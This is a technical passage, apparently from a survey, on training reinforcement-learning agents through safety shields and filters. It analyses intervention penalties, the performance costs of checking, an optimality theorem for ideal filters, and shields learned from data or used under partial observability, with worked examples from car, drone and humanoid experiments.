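*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) shows the expected decline in interventions for a drifting car. If interventions do not decline, aliasing is a likely cause. On the drone task, Markgraf and colleagues' TD3 agents still triggered about 194 interventions per test episode after training with the plain environment design. A penalty weight of 0.5 reduced this to 64, and a weight of 2 reduced it to 46. The return also improved.

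Policies that do not take their filter into account may repeatedly try to cross the boundary at the same place, according to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025). To see whether aliasing is the cause, a developer can plot the critic's estimates over the full range of actions in a few states. A nearly flat line, as in the failed cart runs, means the agent has no direction to learn from. Sometimes the critic instead rates unsafe proposals too highly because the filter has prevented their bad consequences, as *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) points out. Oscillation is easier to spot because the control signal jumps back and forth near a limit.

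An excessive penalty can make the agent too cautious. With the plain environment design, TD3 agents on the pendulum hardly ever triggered the checker, so there was little for a penalty to correct. A penalty with a weight of 2 eliminated interventions but lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. On the energy task, weights of 1 and 2 also eliminated interventions but made the results worse.

A large penalty can increase the number of interventions. For A2C in the navigation task, a penalty weight of 1 raised it from 57 to 100 per episode and lowered the return from −19 to −50. When the best route runs along the boundary, it is safer to start with a small weight and increase it only if the results improve.

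*Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) limits the size of the penalty instead. For a single control, its main term has the form

penalty = 1 − exp(−(correction)²/σ²)

With σ = 2, corrections of 1, 2 and 3 would incur penalties of 0.22, 0.63 and 0.89, and no penalty could exceed 1. This cap keeps a few very large corrections from outweighing the task reward, but it also weakens the training signal for the proposals furthest from the boundary.

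If the reward includes any penalty, developers should plot the task reward without it alongside the number of interventions, so they can catch an agent that avoids interventions by neglecting its task.

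## What checking costs in performance and exploration

Even an agent that has fully adapted to its checker may earn less reward than an agent without one. The rule may forbid the behaviour that earns the most reward, the checker may reject safe actions, or training may fail to find the best policy that the checker allows. The first problem calls for a different rule, the second for a better model, and the third for better training.

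### Three separate costs

To separate them, compare four returns from the same starting state:

- V_free is the highest return of any policy, including those that break the rule.
- V_safe is the highest return of any policy that never breaks the rule.
- V_check is the highest return of any policy that acts through the checker.
- V_agent is the return of the trained agent, acting through the checker.

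The total loss is then a sum of three differences:

V_free − V_agent = (V_free − V_safe) + (V_safe − V_check) + (V_check − V_agent)

From left to right, these are the rule cost, the caution cost and the training gap.

If the car is travelling at 10 m/s, 20 m from the obstacle, and its reward is the distance in metres it covers in the next second, an acceleration of a m/s² earns 10 + a/2. Without the rule, the best choice is 3 m/s², which earns 11.5. The rule allows at most 0 m/s², which earns 10. A checker that underestimates the brakes might allow at most −0.86 m/s², which earns 9.57. If the trained agent brakes at 2 m/s², it earns 9. The total loss is 2.5, of which 1.5 comes from the rule, 0.43 from the checker's caution and 0.57 from the training gap.

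With a sound checker, none of the three costs can be negative. An unsound checker can make the caution cost negative, because the agent may get a higher return by breaking the rule. A return above V_safe is therefore a warning sign that the checker is unsound.

Experiments usually compare the checked agent with one trained without a checker, which has a training gap of its own. The difference they measure is

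rule cost + caution cost + training gap with the checker − training gap without it

If the checker makes the task much easier to learn, the checked agent gets more reward than the unchecked one despite having fewer options. The balance between easier learning and fewer options explains why checking improves performance in some experiments and hurts it in others.

### What needless caution costs

In the car example from the first section, the checker assumes the car can brake at only 4 m/s² when it can actually brake at 5. Because of this one error, the checker rejects any acceleration above about −0.86 m/s², so the car has to brake when it could safely hold its speed.

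One second later, the car is moving at 9.14 m/s with 10.43 m left. The checker assumes it needs all of that distance to stop, so the car must now brake at 4 m/s² or harder. It stops at the obstacle after 3.28 seconds in total. With the right figure, it could hold its speed for one second, brake fully for two and stop in the same place after 3 seconds. The needless braking adds 0.28 seconds, or 9%.

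On an open road, the cautious checker slows the car for the whole trip. Suppose the car's sensors have a range of 40 m and it must always be able to stop within that distance. Ignoring the delay between decisions, it could travel at up to √(2 × 5 × 40) = 20 m/s, but the checker limits it to 17.9 m/s, so each kilometre takes 56 seconds instead of 50.

Heck and colleagues compare shields by the ratio of actions they allow. This ratio is easy to measure but is a poor guide to how much return the agent loses. In the car's first second, the cautious checker rejects about 17% of the safe range, but an agent that would brake at 2 m/s² anyway loses no return. A drone whose shield overestimates the wind, however, may have to fly around a whole building because of one rejected action.

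An overly cautious shield can also keep agents from finishing their task. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tests shields on small grids where two or three agents must reach their targets without colliding. Agents with a conservative shield, which blocked many safe actions, reached their targets less often than agents with a more permissive one.

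### A checker that rejects nothing safe

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, proves that an agent trained with an ideal checker can eventually perform as well as the best safe policy. Many researchers have assumed that a hard safety check limits what an agent can eventually achieve.

Let Ω be the largest set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever. An action is safe if every state that could follow it lies in Ω. Let Φ(s, a) be the action that the system executes when the agent proposes a in state s. An ideal filter meets two conditions in every state of Ω:

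1. Φ(s, a) is safe, whatever the agent proposes.
2. Φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The theorem makes three claims about training through such a filter:

- **Safety.** The agent never leaves Ω, however bad its policy is.
- **Convergence.** A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges with the filter in place.
- **Optimality.** If the agent's return is within ε of the best achievable through the filter, it is also within ε of the best safe policy's return.

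The safety claim follows from the induction in the first section. The filter and the environment together form a new environment. Its rewards are still bounded and its behaviour still does not change over time, so the algorithm's usual convergence proof applies.

The optimality claim compares two equations for the best achievable value of a state:

- through the filter: V(s) = max over all a of [r(s, Φ(s, a)) + γ · E V(s′)]
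- for safe policies: V(s) = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γ · E V(s′)]

Here E V(s′) is the average value of the state that follows the executed action. In the first equation, a ranges over every possible proposal. Condition 1 ensures that the executed action is always safe, and condition 2 ensures that every safe action is executed when it is proposed. The two maxima therefore cover the same set of actions, so the two equations are the same. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so V_check equals V_safe and the caution cost is zero.

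A policy earns the same return whether we describe it by the actions it proposes in the filtered environment or by the actions it executes in the original one. A policy within ε of the best filtered return is therefore within ε of V_safe, which completes the proof.

A small example shows where condition 2 matters. Suppose that in some state, accelerations of −5, −2 and 0 m/s² have long-run values of 3, 6 and 8 when executed, and the filter replaces a proposed 2 m/s² with full braking (−5 m/s²). Proposing −5, −2, 0 or 2 is then worth 3, 6, 8 or 3, so the best value is still 8. If a more cautious filter also replaces 0 with full braking, the values become 3, 6, 3 and 3, and the best falls to 6.

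The proof holds whichever safe action replaces an unsafe one. For the same set of accepted actions, failsafe braking and projection have the same best achievable return, so if one does better in an experiment, the difference must come from the training gap.

The theorem relies on several assumptions, apart from technical conditions on the states and actions:

- An ideal filter exists, and it does not change over time.
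- Every training episode starts in Ω.
- The environment and the reward function do not change, rewards are bounded, and later rewards count for less.
- The learning algorithm meets the conditions of its own convergence proof with the filter in place, such as trying every action often enough.
- The developer keeps the same filter on after training.

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because finding Ω exactly is practical only for systems with a few variables. This assumption also excludes shields that developers update during training. The convergence conditions hold for Q-learning with a table of values, for example, but training a large neural network rarely meets them. As the failed cart runs showed, an agent may never find a good policy even though one exists.

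The theorem covers the caution cost but not the rule cost, so the best safe policy may still earn far less than an unrestricted one. It also doesn't cover how fast the agent learns, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work. An agent could approach the best safe return in the long run and still need ten times as much experience as an unchecked agent.

### Tests with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested filtered training in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. They used a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car must reach a fixed point inside a square wall without hitting the wall or any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle and must not cross the square wall around it.

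The car observes 72 numbers in Goal and 40 in Circle, which is far too many for an exact calculation of Ω. Oh and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and a network that estimates how safe a situation is. They built two filters from these:

- The value filter relies on the network's estimate. If the estimate is below a threshold, the fallback policy takes over.
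- The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It accepts the action only if the car practically comes to a stop without a violation.

They trained SAC agents with each filter and compared them with two unfiltered agents. One used plain SAC, with every episode ending at the first violation. The other used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), one of the soft methods described earlier. They ran each method five times, with 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

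| Method | Violations, Goal | Violations, Circle | Return, Goal | Return, Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout filter | none | none | similar to plain SAC | highest |
| SAC, value filter | some | some | similar to plain SAC | similar to plain SAC |
| Plain SAC | second most | most | similar to filtered SAC | below the rollout filter |
| CPO | most | second most | much lower | almost none |

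With much longer training, CPO caught up on Goal and reached the level of plain SAC on Circle.

The value filter allowed violations because a neural network only approximates the true safety of a state. Where the network overestimates safety, the filter lets the car continue into a state from which a crash is unavoidable. The rollout filter simulates the same fallback policy instead of relying on an estimate. If the fallback is bad, the simulated car fails to stop and the filter rejects the action. A bad fallback therefore makes the rollout filter stricter, but the filter remains sound as long as the simulation is accurate.

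Neither filter is ideal in the theorem's sense. The rollout filter may reject a safe action when the fallback is too crude to stop in time. The experiments therefore don't test the theorem directly, but they suggest that a reasonably permissive filter can be good enough.

On Circle, the rollout filter also made learning much faster. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because the reward encourages high speed near the wall. An unfiltered agent that seeks more reward often hits the wall, which ends the episode, while the filtered agent continues and gathers useful experience. On Goal, the car can often drive straight to its target without coming near an obstacle, so the filter had fewer crashes to prevent and saved little time.

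This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The value filter also prevented many crashes but did not speed up learning on Circle as much, possibly because it rejected more safe actions.

The comparison also leaves out the experience needed to build the filters. Training the fallback policy took 2 million steps, 20 times the budget for Goal and 13 times the budget for Circle. The same filter can serve any number of tasks in the same environment, so this extra training matters less to a developer who plans to train many agents.

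### When checking speeds up learning

Other experiments also found that agents learned faster with checks when an unchecked agent would fail often. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Pranger and Könighofer describe MiniGridSafe, their library of small grid worlds with slippery floors and moving opponents. They compared PPO agents with and without probabilistic shields that masked risky actions, averaging results over five runs.

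In one world, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava. On slippery tiles it slides north or south with a probability of 0.1, depending on the tile. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

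In another environment, the agent has to avoid a patrolling opponent. Pranger and Könighofer set the threshold to 0 and computed the shield as if the opponent would do whatever was worst for the agent. The opponent followed a fixed route, so the shield probably blocked some safe moves. The shielded agent still learned quickly to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent and its reward stayed low. The shield made learning easier, which more than made up for any reward lost to its caution.

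*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which a drone had to deliver a package while a second drone moved around the same grid. The shield was designed on the assumption that the second drone was trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never collided. The unshielded agent collided during training and took several times as long to learn, but it eventually earned about as much reward.

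For continuous control, *CBF-RL* (2025) reports faster convergence when control barrier functions filter a robot's actions during training. In drone experiments by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, filtered training kept most of its speed advantage even against the fastest agent trained with a violation penalty. The filtered agent reached 80% of its final return seven times faster and needed 1.8 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200.

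Part of that gain came from the safe starting states, which made learning much faster, rather than from blocking unsafe actions. A developer with a slow filter could use it only to choose starting states. This would add little computing time, but it would not keep training safe.

In these tasks, the agent can easily fail by accident, and failing teaches it little about its goal. The checker's designer has already worked out how to avoid failure, so the agent can concentrate on the rest of the task. Checking helps less when random exploration is mostly harmless, as in Goal.

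### When checking hurts

The usual objection to a fixed checker is that it hinders exploration. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that a restrictive shield may keep the agent from discovering the best policy, and that visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task. An ideal filter allows every safe action, so it rules out no safe policy. The agent cannot learn from its own crashes, but it does not need to avoid them by itself while the filter is on. The objection is stronger when the checker rejects safe actions, because the agent never finds out what reward they would have brought.

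Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues measured a clear loss of return in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In their gravity task, an agent earns rewards at a series of checkpoints near a gravity well. The closer the agent gets to the well, the more likely the well is to drag it in, and the later checkpoints are riskier.

The experiments compared agents trained without a shield, with a shield given the true probabilities, and with shields that estimated the probabilities from experience during training. Each result is an average over 100 runs.

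| Shield | Steps it looks ahead | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| True probabilities | 100 | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Estimated probabilities | 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Estimated probabilities | 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| Estimated probabilities | 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Estimated probabilities | 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

The shield with the true probabilities lowered the reward by about a third. Most of this loss probably comes from the safety rule itself, since the unshielded agent earned its reward by taking risks that made almost every episode unsafe. Replacing the true probabilities with cautious estimates, at the same 100 steps, lowered the reward by another 11.6 points and made the agent hardly any safer. This second loss combines the effect of the added caution with any change in the training gap.

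Having the shield look further ahead made the agent safer but lowered its reward, from 24.61 at 6 steps to 1.24 at 200. The shield with the highest reward failed in nearly half of all episodes, so reward alone is a poor basis for choosing the horizon.

In another task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it may slip at every step. Without a shield, it took the risky road, received a reward of 9.57 and had an accident in 40.1% of episodes. Shields that checked at most 75 steps ahead changed nothing. Those that checked at least 100 steps ahead made it take the safe road, where it had no accidents but its reward fell to 5.12. Better training could not recover the lost reward, because it was only available on the risky road.

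Brorholt and colleagues also found direct evidence that a shield can hinder exploration. When the agent could explore only actions that the estimated shield allowed, it stuck to the first acceptable route in two of the five tasks and missed better ones, because the shield had no data on the other routes and kept blocking them. A fixed shield with a correct model doesn't have this problem.

A robot can also lose return because its task and its safety rule conflict. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained a filter to keep a simulated humanoid with 29 joints out of an area reserved for people. The paper counted entering this area as unsafe, but not falling over. When the robot only had to walk, the filter raised the share of safe episodes from 80.4% to 99.95% and lowered the return by 3%. When something pushed the robot at the start, the filter raised the share from 21.5% to 85.5%,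 but lowered the return by 35%, because the robot had learned to fall away from the protected area instead of trying to keep its balance.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler filter that adjusts only the robot's walking speed and direction, and assumes that both can change instantly. In the walking task, this filter also kept 99.95% of episodes safe, but only with settings that lowered the return by 10% to 14%. Part of that loss may have occurred because the walking policy was trained without the filter.

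### Measuring each cost

If the model has finitely many states, a computer can calculate V_free, V_safe and V_check by solving the same value equation three times, first with all actions, then with only the safe ones, and finally with only those the check accepts. Testing the trained agent gives V_agent, and subtraction then gives the three losses in performance.

A small continuous example in *FAITH* shows such a breakdown. An object moves along a line and can accelerate in either direction. It must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest at a distance of 2. The best safe controller has a known formula, so its return is a reliable reference.

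| Controller | Average return |
|---|---|
| Best safe controller | −219.37 |
| PPO trained through an exact filter | −219.40 |
| PPO trained through a simplified, over-cautious filter | −241.39 |
| PPO trained through a learned filter | −220.64 |
| Same method, but PPO trained without the filter | −230.45 |

With the exact filter, the agent came within 0.03 of the best safe return, as the theorem predicts. The over-cautious filter lowered the return by about 22 points. When Zhang and colleagues loosened this filter too far, the agent broke the rule in every episode and got a return of −187.46. The best return without the rule, V_free, must be at least that high, so the rule lowers the best possible return by at least 32 points.

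Larger systems rarely have a known best controller, so developers have to estimate V_free. They can bound it from below by training an agent without a checker in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, and measuring its return without safety penalties. The gap between that return and the checked agent's return shows whether there is much to gain, but not which of the three losses is responsible.

To test whether an overly strict checker is lowering performance, developers can make it more permissive while keeping it sound, for instance by measuring a car's brakes more accurately or letting a predictive filter plan further ahead. If the agent's return rises after retraining, the old checker was probably too strict. Another test, which takes less computation, is to simulate a sample of rejected actions, each followed by the best available fallback. If the car always stays safe after an action,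 rejecting it may have been needless. A few random simulations can't confirm this, though, because the checker may have rejected the action to guard against a rare gust that none of them included.

The training gap is easiest to see when another controller outperforms the trained agent with the same checker. If a hand-written controller earns 10 points more, the training gap is at least 10 points. Differences between runs can also show the gap. In the cart experiment by Kushwaha and Biron, successful runs earned about 136 points, but four of the ten runs failed and lowered the average to about 90, so the average training gap was at least 40 points.

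In the moving-object example, agents given the filter only after training did about 10 points worse than agents trained with it. Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect on a version of the Circle task, where the average return was 19.2 for agents trained with the filter and 9.0 for agents trained without it.

The difference was smaller for the simulated drone of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues. Their best agent without a filter earned 229.0 points, and adding the filter after training lowered this to 208.3. An agent trained with the filter earned 214.1, recovering about 6 of the 21 points lost. At least some of the remaining 15 were lost by obeying the rule itself, because the path set for the drone deliberately ran outside the permitted region.

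## Training when the environment is only partly known

A designer may know that a gust can push a drone off course but not how often this happens beside a particular building. Measuring this requires flying the drone there, but a shield designed for the worst case blocks those flights, so the designer can't collect the data that might justify a less strict shield.

When the environment is only partly known, developers can collect data in a simulator, accept some risk during training, or start from a small region known to be safe and extend it. Their choice determines what kind of guarantee remains.

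### Estimating the probabilities

Suppose a drone has made 100 recorded moves from a cell and a gust caught it on 10 of them. The obvious estimate is 10%, but the true probability could be well above that. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true value lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the observed share, where n is the number of recorded moves. For n = 100 and δ = 0.001 the margin is 19.5 percentage points, so the gust probability may be anywhere from 0 to 29.5%. With 10,000 moves the margin shrinks to about 2 points. A model contains many such probabilities, so each one gets only a small share of the total permitted error, which widens all the intervals.

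A shield can then calculate risks using the worst values in the intervals. In the drone grid from earlier, flying east from cell 2A leads to a crash only if the drone reaches 3A and two gusts follow. The true risk is 0.9%, but with 100 moves recorded for each cell and action, it could be as high as 0.295², or 8.7%, so a shield with a 5% threshold blocks the move. With 10,000 moves, the worst case is 1.3%, and the shield allows it.

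An optimistic shield uses the most favourable values instead. It would allow the move from the start, which helps exploration but gives no protection against dangers that have not yet appeared in the data.

### A shield that changes during training

Brorholt and colleagues, whose results on lost reward appeared in the previous section, combine estimation and training in one loop. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. By default, the loop runs as follows:

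1. Estimate an interval for every unknown probability. At the start there are no data, so the intervals are wide.
2. Compute a shield from the worst values in the intervals. It accepts an action if the agent could then stay safe for 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action passes, it accepts those within one percentage point of the safest.
3. Train the agent for 1,000 episodes and count where each action leads. On 95% of steps the agent takes the best action that the shield accepts. On the other 5% it takes a random action, which the shield does not check.
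4. Return to step 1 with the new counts.

The loop deliberately leaves some actions unchecked because, as the previous section described, the agent missed better routes in two of the tasks when every action was checked. But an agent that takes 100 steps makes about five unchecked moves, and any of them could cause an accident. The loop reduces violations during training but doesn't rule them out.

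The default intervals carry no statistical guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues also tested intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, which have one but need more data and sometimes stayed too wide to be useful. Heck and colleagues point out that a shield built on a learned model can provide provable safety only if the model's accuracy is guaranteed.

In most of the five tasks, the adaptive shield allowed about as many violations during training as a shield that knew the true probabilities. The model improved most at the first update, after 1,000 episodes. In three tasks, the reward dropped at that point because the new shield accepted very different actions from the old one. The reward then recovered as the agent adapted.

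The best interval between updates varied from task to task. The table shows the average reward of the final policy and its probability of an unsafe episode. In "aircraft", the agent must keep clear of a plane that changes altitude at random. In "antlion", the agent must walk around a predator and may slip towards it. In "sinkholes", the agent must reach one of several goals without falling into a hole.

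| Task | Update every 250 episodes | Update every 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94, 12.9% unsafe | 14.72, 7.0% unsafe |
| Antlion | −10.74, 9.7% unsafe | 6.06, 4.0% unsafe |
| Sinkholes | 78.71, 5.4% unsafe | 57.93, 3.6% unsafe |
| Gravity | −2.32, 0.0% unsafe | 12.92, 8.2% unsafe |

Assuming the worst did not always make the agent safer. In the aircraft task, the agent first found a mediocre route and gathered a lot of data on it. The intervals there narrowed, so the route looked safer than others the agent had hardly tried. The shield then forced the agent to stay on it. An optimistic shield let the agent try the alternatives.

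Pranger and colleagues were already recomputing shields at regular intervals in 2021. Tappler et al. (*Automata Learning meets Shielding*, 2022) dropped the assumption that the designer knows which transitions are possible, and learned those from data as well.

### Collecting the data first

If a simulator can start from any state, developers can collect the data before training, and crashes during collection do no harm. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They estimate probability intervals from simulated moves and extend the risk-budget shield described earlier so that the budget holds for every set of probabilities within those intervals.

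The resulting guarantee combines the permitted risk of breaking the rule with the confidence that the true model lies within the intervals. If the permitted risk is 5% and the confidence is 95%, the data collection had at least a 95% chance of producing a shield that keeps the risk at or below 5%. In the remaining cases the risk may be higher, and the shield's behaviour may not reveal it.

Data alone cannot show that a transition is impossible. If 100 trials of an action produce no crash, a standard 95% confidence interval still includes crash probabilities of up to 3.6%. The designer therefore has to know which transitions exist, or assume that every possible transition has some minimum probability, so that enough samples would have revealed it.

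Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the shield can reduce return below that of the best safe policy. The limit tightens as the intervals narrow, provided that some policy is safer than the rule requires.

The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Shields that ignored the uncertainty and used the most likely probabilities often missed the safety threshold when samples were few. The new shields met it throughout. Agents using them earned low rewards when samples were few, but approached the rewards earned with a shield based on the true model as the data grew. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, however, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the threshold. Each measurement used only 15 test episodes and three random seeds. That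 is enough to expose a bad shield but not to confirm a precise risk, so the case for the method rests mainly on the proof.

For continuous systems, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a statistical model that predicts the next state and the prediction's margin of error. The shield accepts an action if a backup policy could then bring the system to an invariant set while keeping every predicted state, including its margin, inside the safe region. The guarantee requires that the margins are right with a known probability, that the system responds smoothly, and that the prediction errors follow something close to a bell curve.

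### Invariant sets from data

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, estimate the invariant set itself. They look for a set of states where, from every state in the set, some policy keeps the system inside it for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. They guarantee with confidence at least η that the set they find has this property.

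The method assumes that the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of known features, such as wave-shaped functions of position and speed, with unknown weights. It estimates from the data how likely each action is to keep the system inside the set, then subtracts a margin to get the action's score. The margin is large where similar data are scarce, so actions that the agent has rarely tried get low scores and the checker rejects them. The calculation works backwards from step N to the present, removing states whose score is below 1 − ε, and repeats until there are no more states to remove.

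Hashimoto and colleagues use one dataset to construct a candidate set and a separate one to certify it. Using the same data for both would break the guarantee, because the search considers many possible sets and the one it selects may look safe only by chance in that data. The certification data must come from independent runs under a policy fixed in advance, and each later update needs new certification data.

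The guarantee covers only N steps. The training procedure uses N = 1, so the risk still builds up over a run, as it does with the per-step limits described earlier. The designer must also supply an initial safe set.

A test of the shield used a version of MountainCar, where a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. This version left out the simulator's usual limits on position and speed so that the car could break the safety rule. With the learning algorithm DQN, the shield raised the number of runs without a violation from 9 of 30 to all 30, and the number that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28. With SARSA, violation-free runs also rose from 9 to 30, but the number that reached the goal fell from 23 to 20, probably because the shield limited the speed the car could build up.

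These results show that the shield can work, but they don't test the promised confidence level, because Hashimoto and colleagues tuned the margin instead of deriving it from the theorem. The results also come from a car with only two state variables. The method places a 200-by-30 grid over the car's states, and the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### A verifier inside the training loop

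Calling a verifier repeatedly during training goes back to REVEL, which Anderson, Verma and colleagues introduced in 2020 in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*. REVEL uses a fixed worst-case model rather than learning one, and improves the shield as the agent learns.

The obvious approach would be to verify the neural policy after every update, but this took far too long. Leading tools of the time failed to verify a single one of their networks within half an hour. REVEL instead pairs a neural policy f with a simple fallback policy g, made of linear rules for different regions of the state space. A verifier proves g safe by finding an invariant set φ. The combined policy is

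h(s) = f(s) if every possible next state lies in φ, and g(s) otherwise

Only g needs a proof, so f can change freely. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Train a neural network to imitate the current fallback.
2. Improve the network by reinforcement learning, with g and φ unchanged.
3. Build a new fallback that imitates the improved combined policy as closely as possible, and have the verifier prove it safe with a new φ.

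A better fallback can give the network more freedom. Suppose the first fallback for the car in the braking example brakes at 2 m/s². At speed v, its invariant set requires the car to be at least v²/4 from the obstacle, so at 20 m the car can travel at no more than 8.9 m/s. The network may learn to brake harder, which is allowed because it keeps the car inside the set. If the next fallback copies the network and brakes at 5 m/s², the limit rises to 14.1 m/s.

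Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated control tasks. On seven of them, it performed at least as well as DDPG, an ordinary learning algorithm with a penalty for violations. It beat a version of itself with a fixed shield on four tasks, two of them by a wide margin. DDPG and the constrained method CPO each broke the safety rule during training on eight of the ten tasks. In one task, a car had to follow another as closely as possible. DDPG and CPO crashed into the car ahead, the version with the fixed shield slowed down early, and REVEL closed the gap faster without crashing.

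The proofs took a long time. On all but the two simplest tasks, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its training time building shields. In one road task, building shields took 19,492 seconds, compared with 1,015 seconds for training the network.

Anderson and colleagues named the fixed worst-case model as a limitation, and the estimation methods above address it for systems with few states or variables. Other methods reduce the work of repeating proofs. For example, Feng and colleagues use one proof to cover a range of braking strengths, so new data can narrow the range without a new proof.

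### Filters learned together with the policy

For a humanoid robot with 29 joints, neither a proof nor a grid of states is practical. FAITH, the method by Zhang and colleagues mentioned in the previous section, learns its filter from experience without a model. It trains a network to estimate

Q(s, a) = max{h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)}

Here h(s) measures harm and is above zero when s breaks the rule, and s′ is the next state. Q is the worst harm that will ever occur if the agent takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. An action is safe if Q is at most 0.

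In the braking example, let h be minus the distance to the obstacle. Full braking leaves at least 10 m, so Q is −10. Holding the speed brings the car to a stop exactly at the obstacle, so Q is 0. If the car accelerates at 3 m/s², it would need 8.4 m more than it has, so Q is 8.4.

A second network, the filter, learns to change the proposed action as little as possible and is penalised when the estimated Q is too high. The task policy trains through this filter and optimises only the task reward. At run time the robot only has to evaluate the networks. In two simpler tasks, this was 18 times faster than searching for a safe action by sampling.

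The filter also works when no safe action exists, where projection would fail. In some episodes of tests where something pushed the humanoid, every method let the robot enter the protected area. FAITH reduced the average maximum depth of intrusion in those episodes by about 40% compared with no filter, although the results varied widely.

The induction argument from the first section does not hold for FAITH, because it requires every accepted action to be safe and FAITH's filter can accept unsafe ones. If the network's estimate of Q for the car is 1 m too low, the filter accepts accelerations up to about 0.39 m/s², and every one above zero leads to a crash. A margin would prevent this only if it exceeded the network's largest error, which is unknown. Zhang and colleagues state that the learned controller has no formal guarantee.

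Unlike a proof, the filter also depends on its settings. On the task with an object moving along a line, FAITH maintained safety in every test episode that had a safe start. When Zhang and colleagues cut the maximum safety penalty to a quarter of its original value, only 0.01% of these episodes were safe. When they instead left out practice runs with the backup policy, an average of 84% were safe, and the share varied greatly between training runs.

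Training is not safe either, because the networks learn about danger partly from violations. After training, the evidence for safety comes from tests. If 4,000 independent test episodes pass without a violation, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.07% at 95% confidence, and this bound applies only while the robot operates in conditions like those tested.

### When the agent cannot see the state

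The checkers described so far look up or calculate what is safe in the current state, but an agent may not know which state it is in. Carr, Jansen and colleagues addressed this problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023) with a shield that tracks the set of states the agent could be in.

Suppose the drone in the wind flies north from 2A and cannot detect whether a gust blew it off course. It could now be in 2B or 3B. Flying east would be safe from 2B but not from 3B, so the shield allows only north. If a sensor then shows that the drone is in column 2, 2B is the only possible position and the shield allows both north and east.

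After each action, the shield finds every state that could follow from the current set of possible states and removes those that conflict with the new observation. It accepts an action only if the agent can still avoid failure from every set that could result. This action and every later one must be safe in all the states the agent could be in at that point, so checking each state separately would not be enough.

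None of this requires probabilities. To guarantee that the agent avoids bad states, the model must include every transition that can occur, though it may also include others. To guarantee that the agent also eventually reaches its goal, the model must include exactly the transitions that can occur, and the agent must keep trying every allowed action. The number of possible sets can be enormous. Even the 20-cell grid has about a million, but Carr and colleagues still computed all their shields within a few minutes.

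The experiments used several learning algorithms on six grid tasks with hidden information, such as avoiding robots that the agent can see only from nearby. The table gives results for the algorithm REINFORCE over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the tasks. It counts at most one violation per episode.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
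| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

In the last two rows, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes. For the gradual version, Carr and colleagues then applied it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. The agent occasionally took a forbidden action and received a negative reward for it, while the shield still prevented most mistakes. An agent that loses its shield suddenly has never experienced the consequences of the actions the shield had blocked. With gradual removal, the agent earned about as much reward as the one that kept its shield, but it still committed a few violations.

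Telling the agent which states it could be in, without blocking any actions, helped it learn but did not make it safe. The shield helped more. In one task with obstacles, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield and reached the goal after about 47 steps with one. In another task, it reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one, so even with the shield the agent had few successes to learn from.

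### Convergence when the checker changes

The optimality theorem in the previous section assumes a fixed filter. When the filter changes, the same proposal can lead to a different executed action, so the agent's past estimates may be wrong.

In the example given with the theorem, a cautious filter replaces a proposed acceleration of 0 with full braking, so the agent learns that proposing 0 has a value of only 3. New data then show that holding the speed is safe, and the updated filter allows it. Proposing 0 now has a value of 8, but the agent's estimate is still 3, so it chooses braking at 2 m/s², which has a value of 6. Unless the agent keeps exploring, it may never correct this estimate.

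Off-policy algorithms can reduce this problem by storing the executed action instead of the proposed one, as Hashimoto and colleagues do with DQN. A record that full braking led to a certain state stays true if the checker changes, but a record that proposing 0 led there may not.

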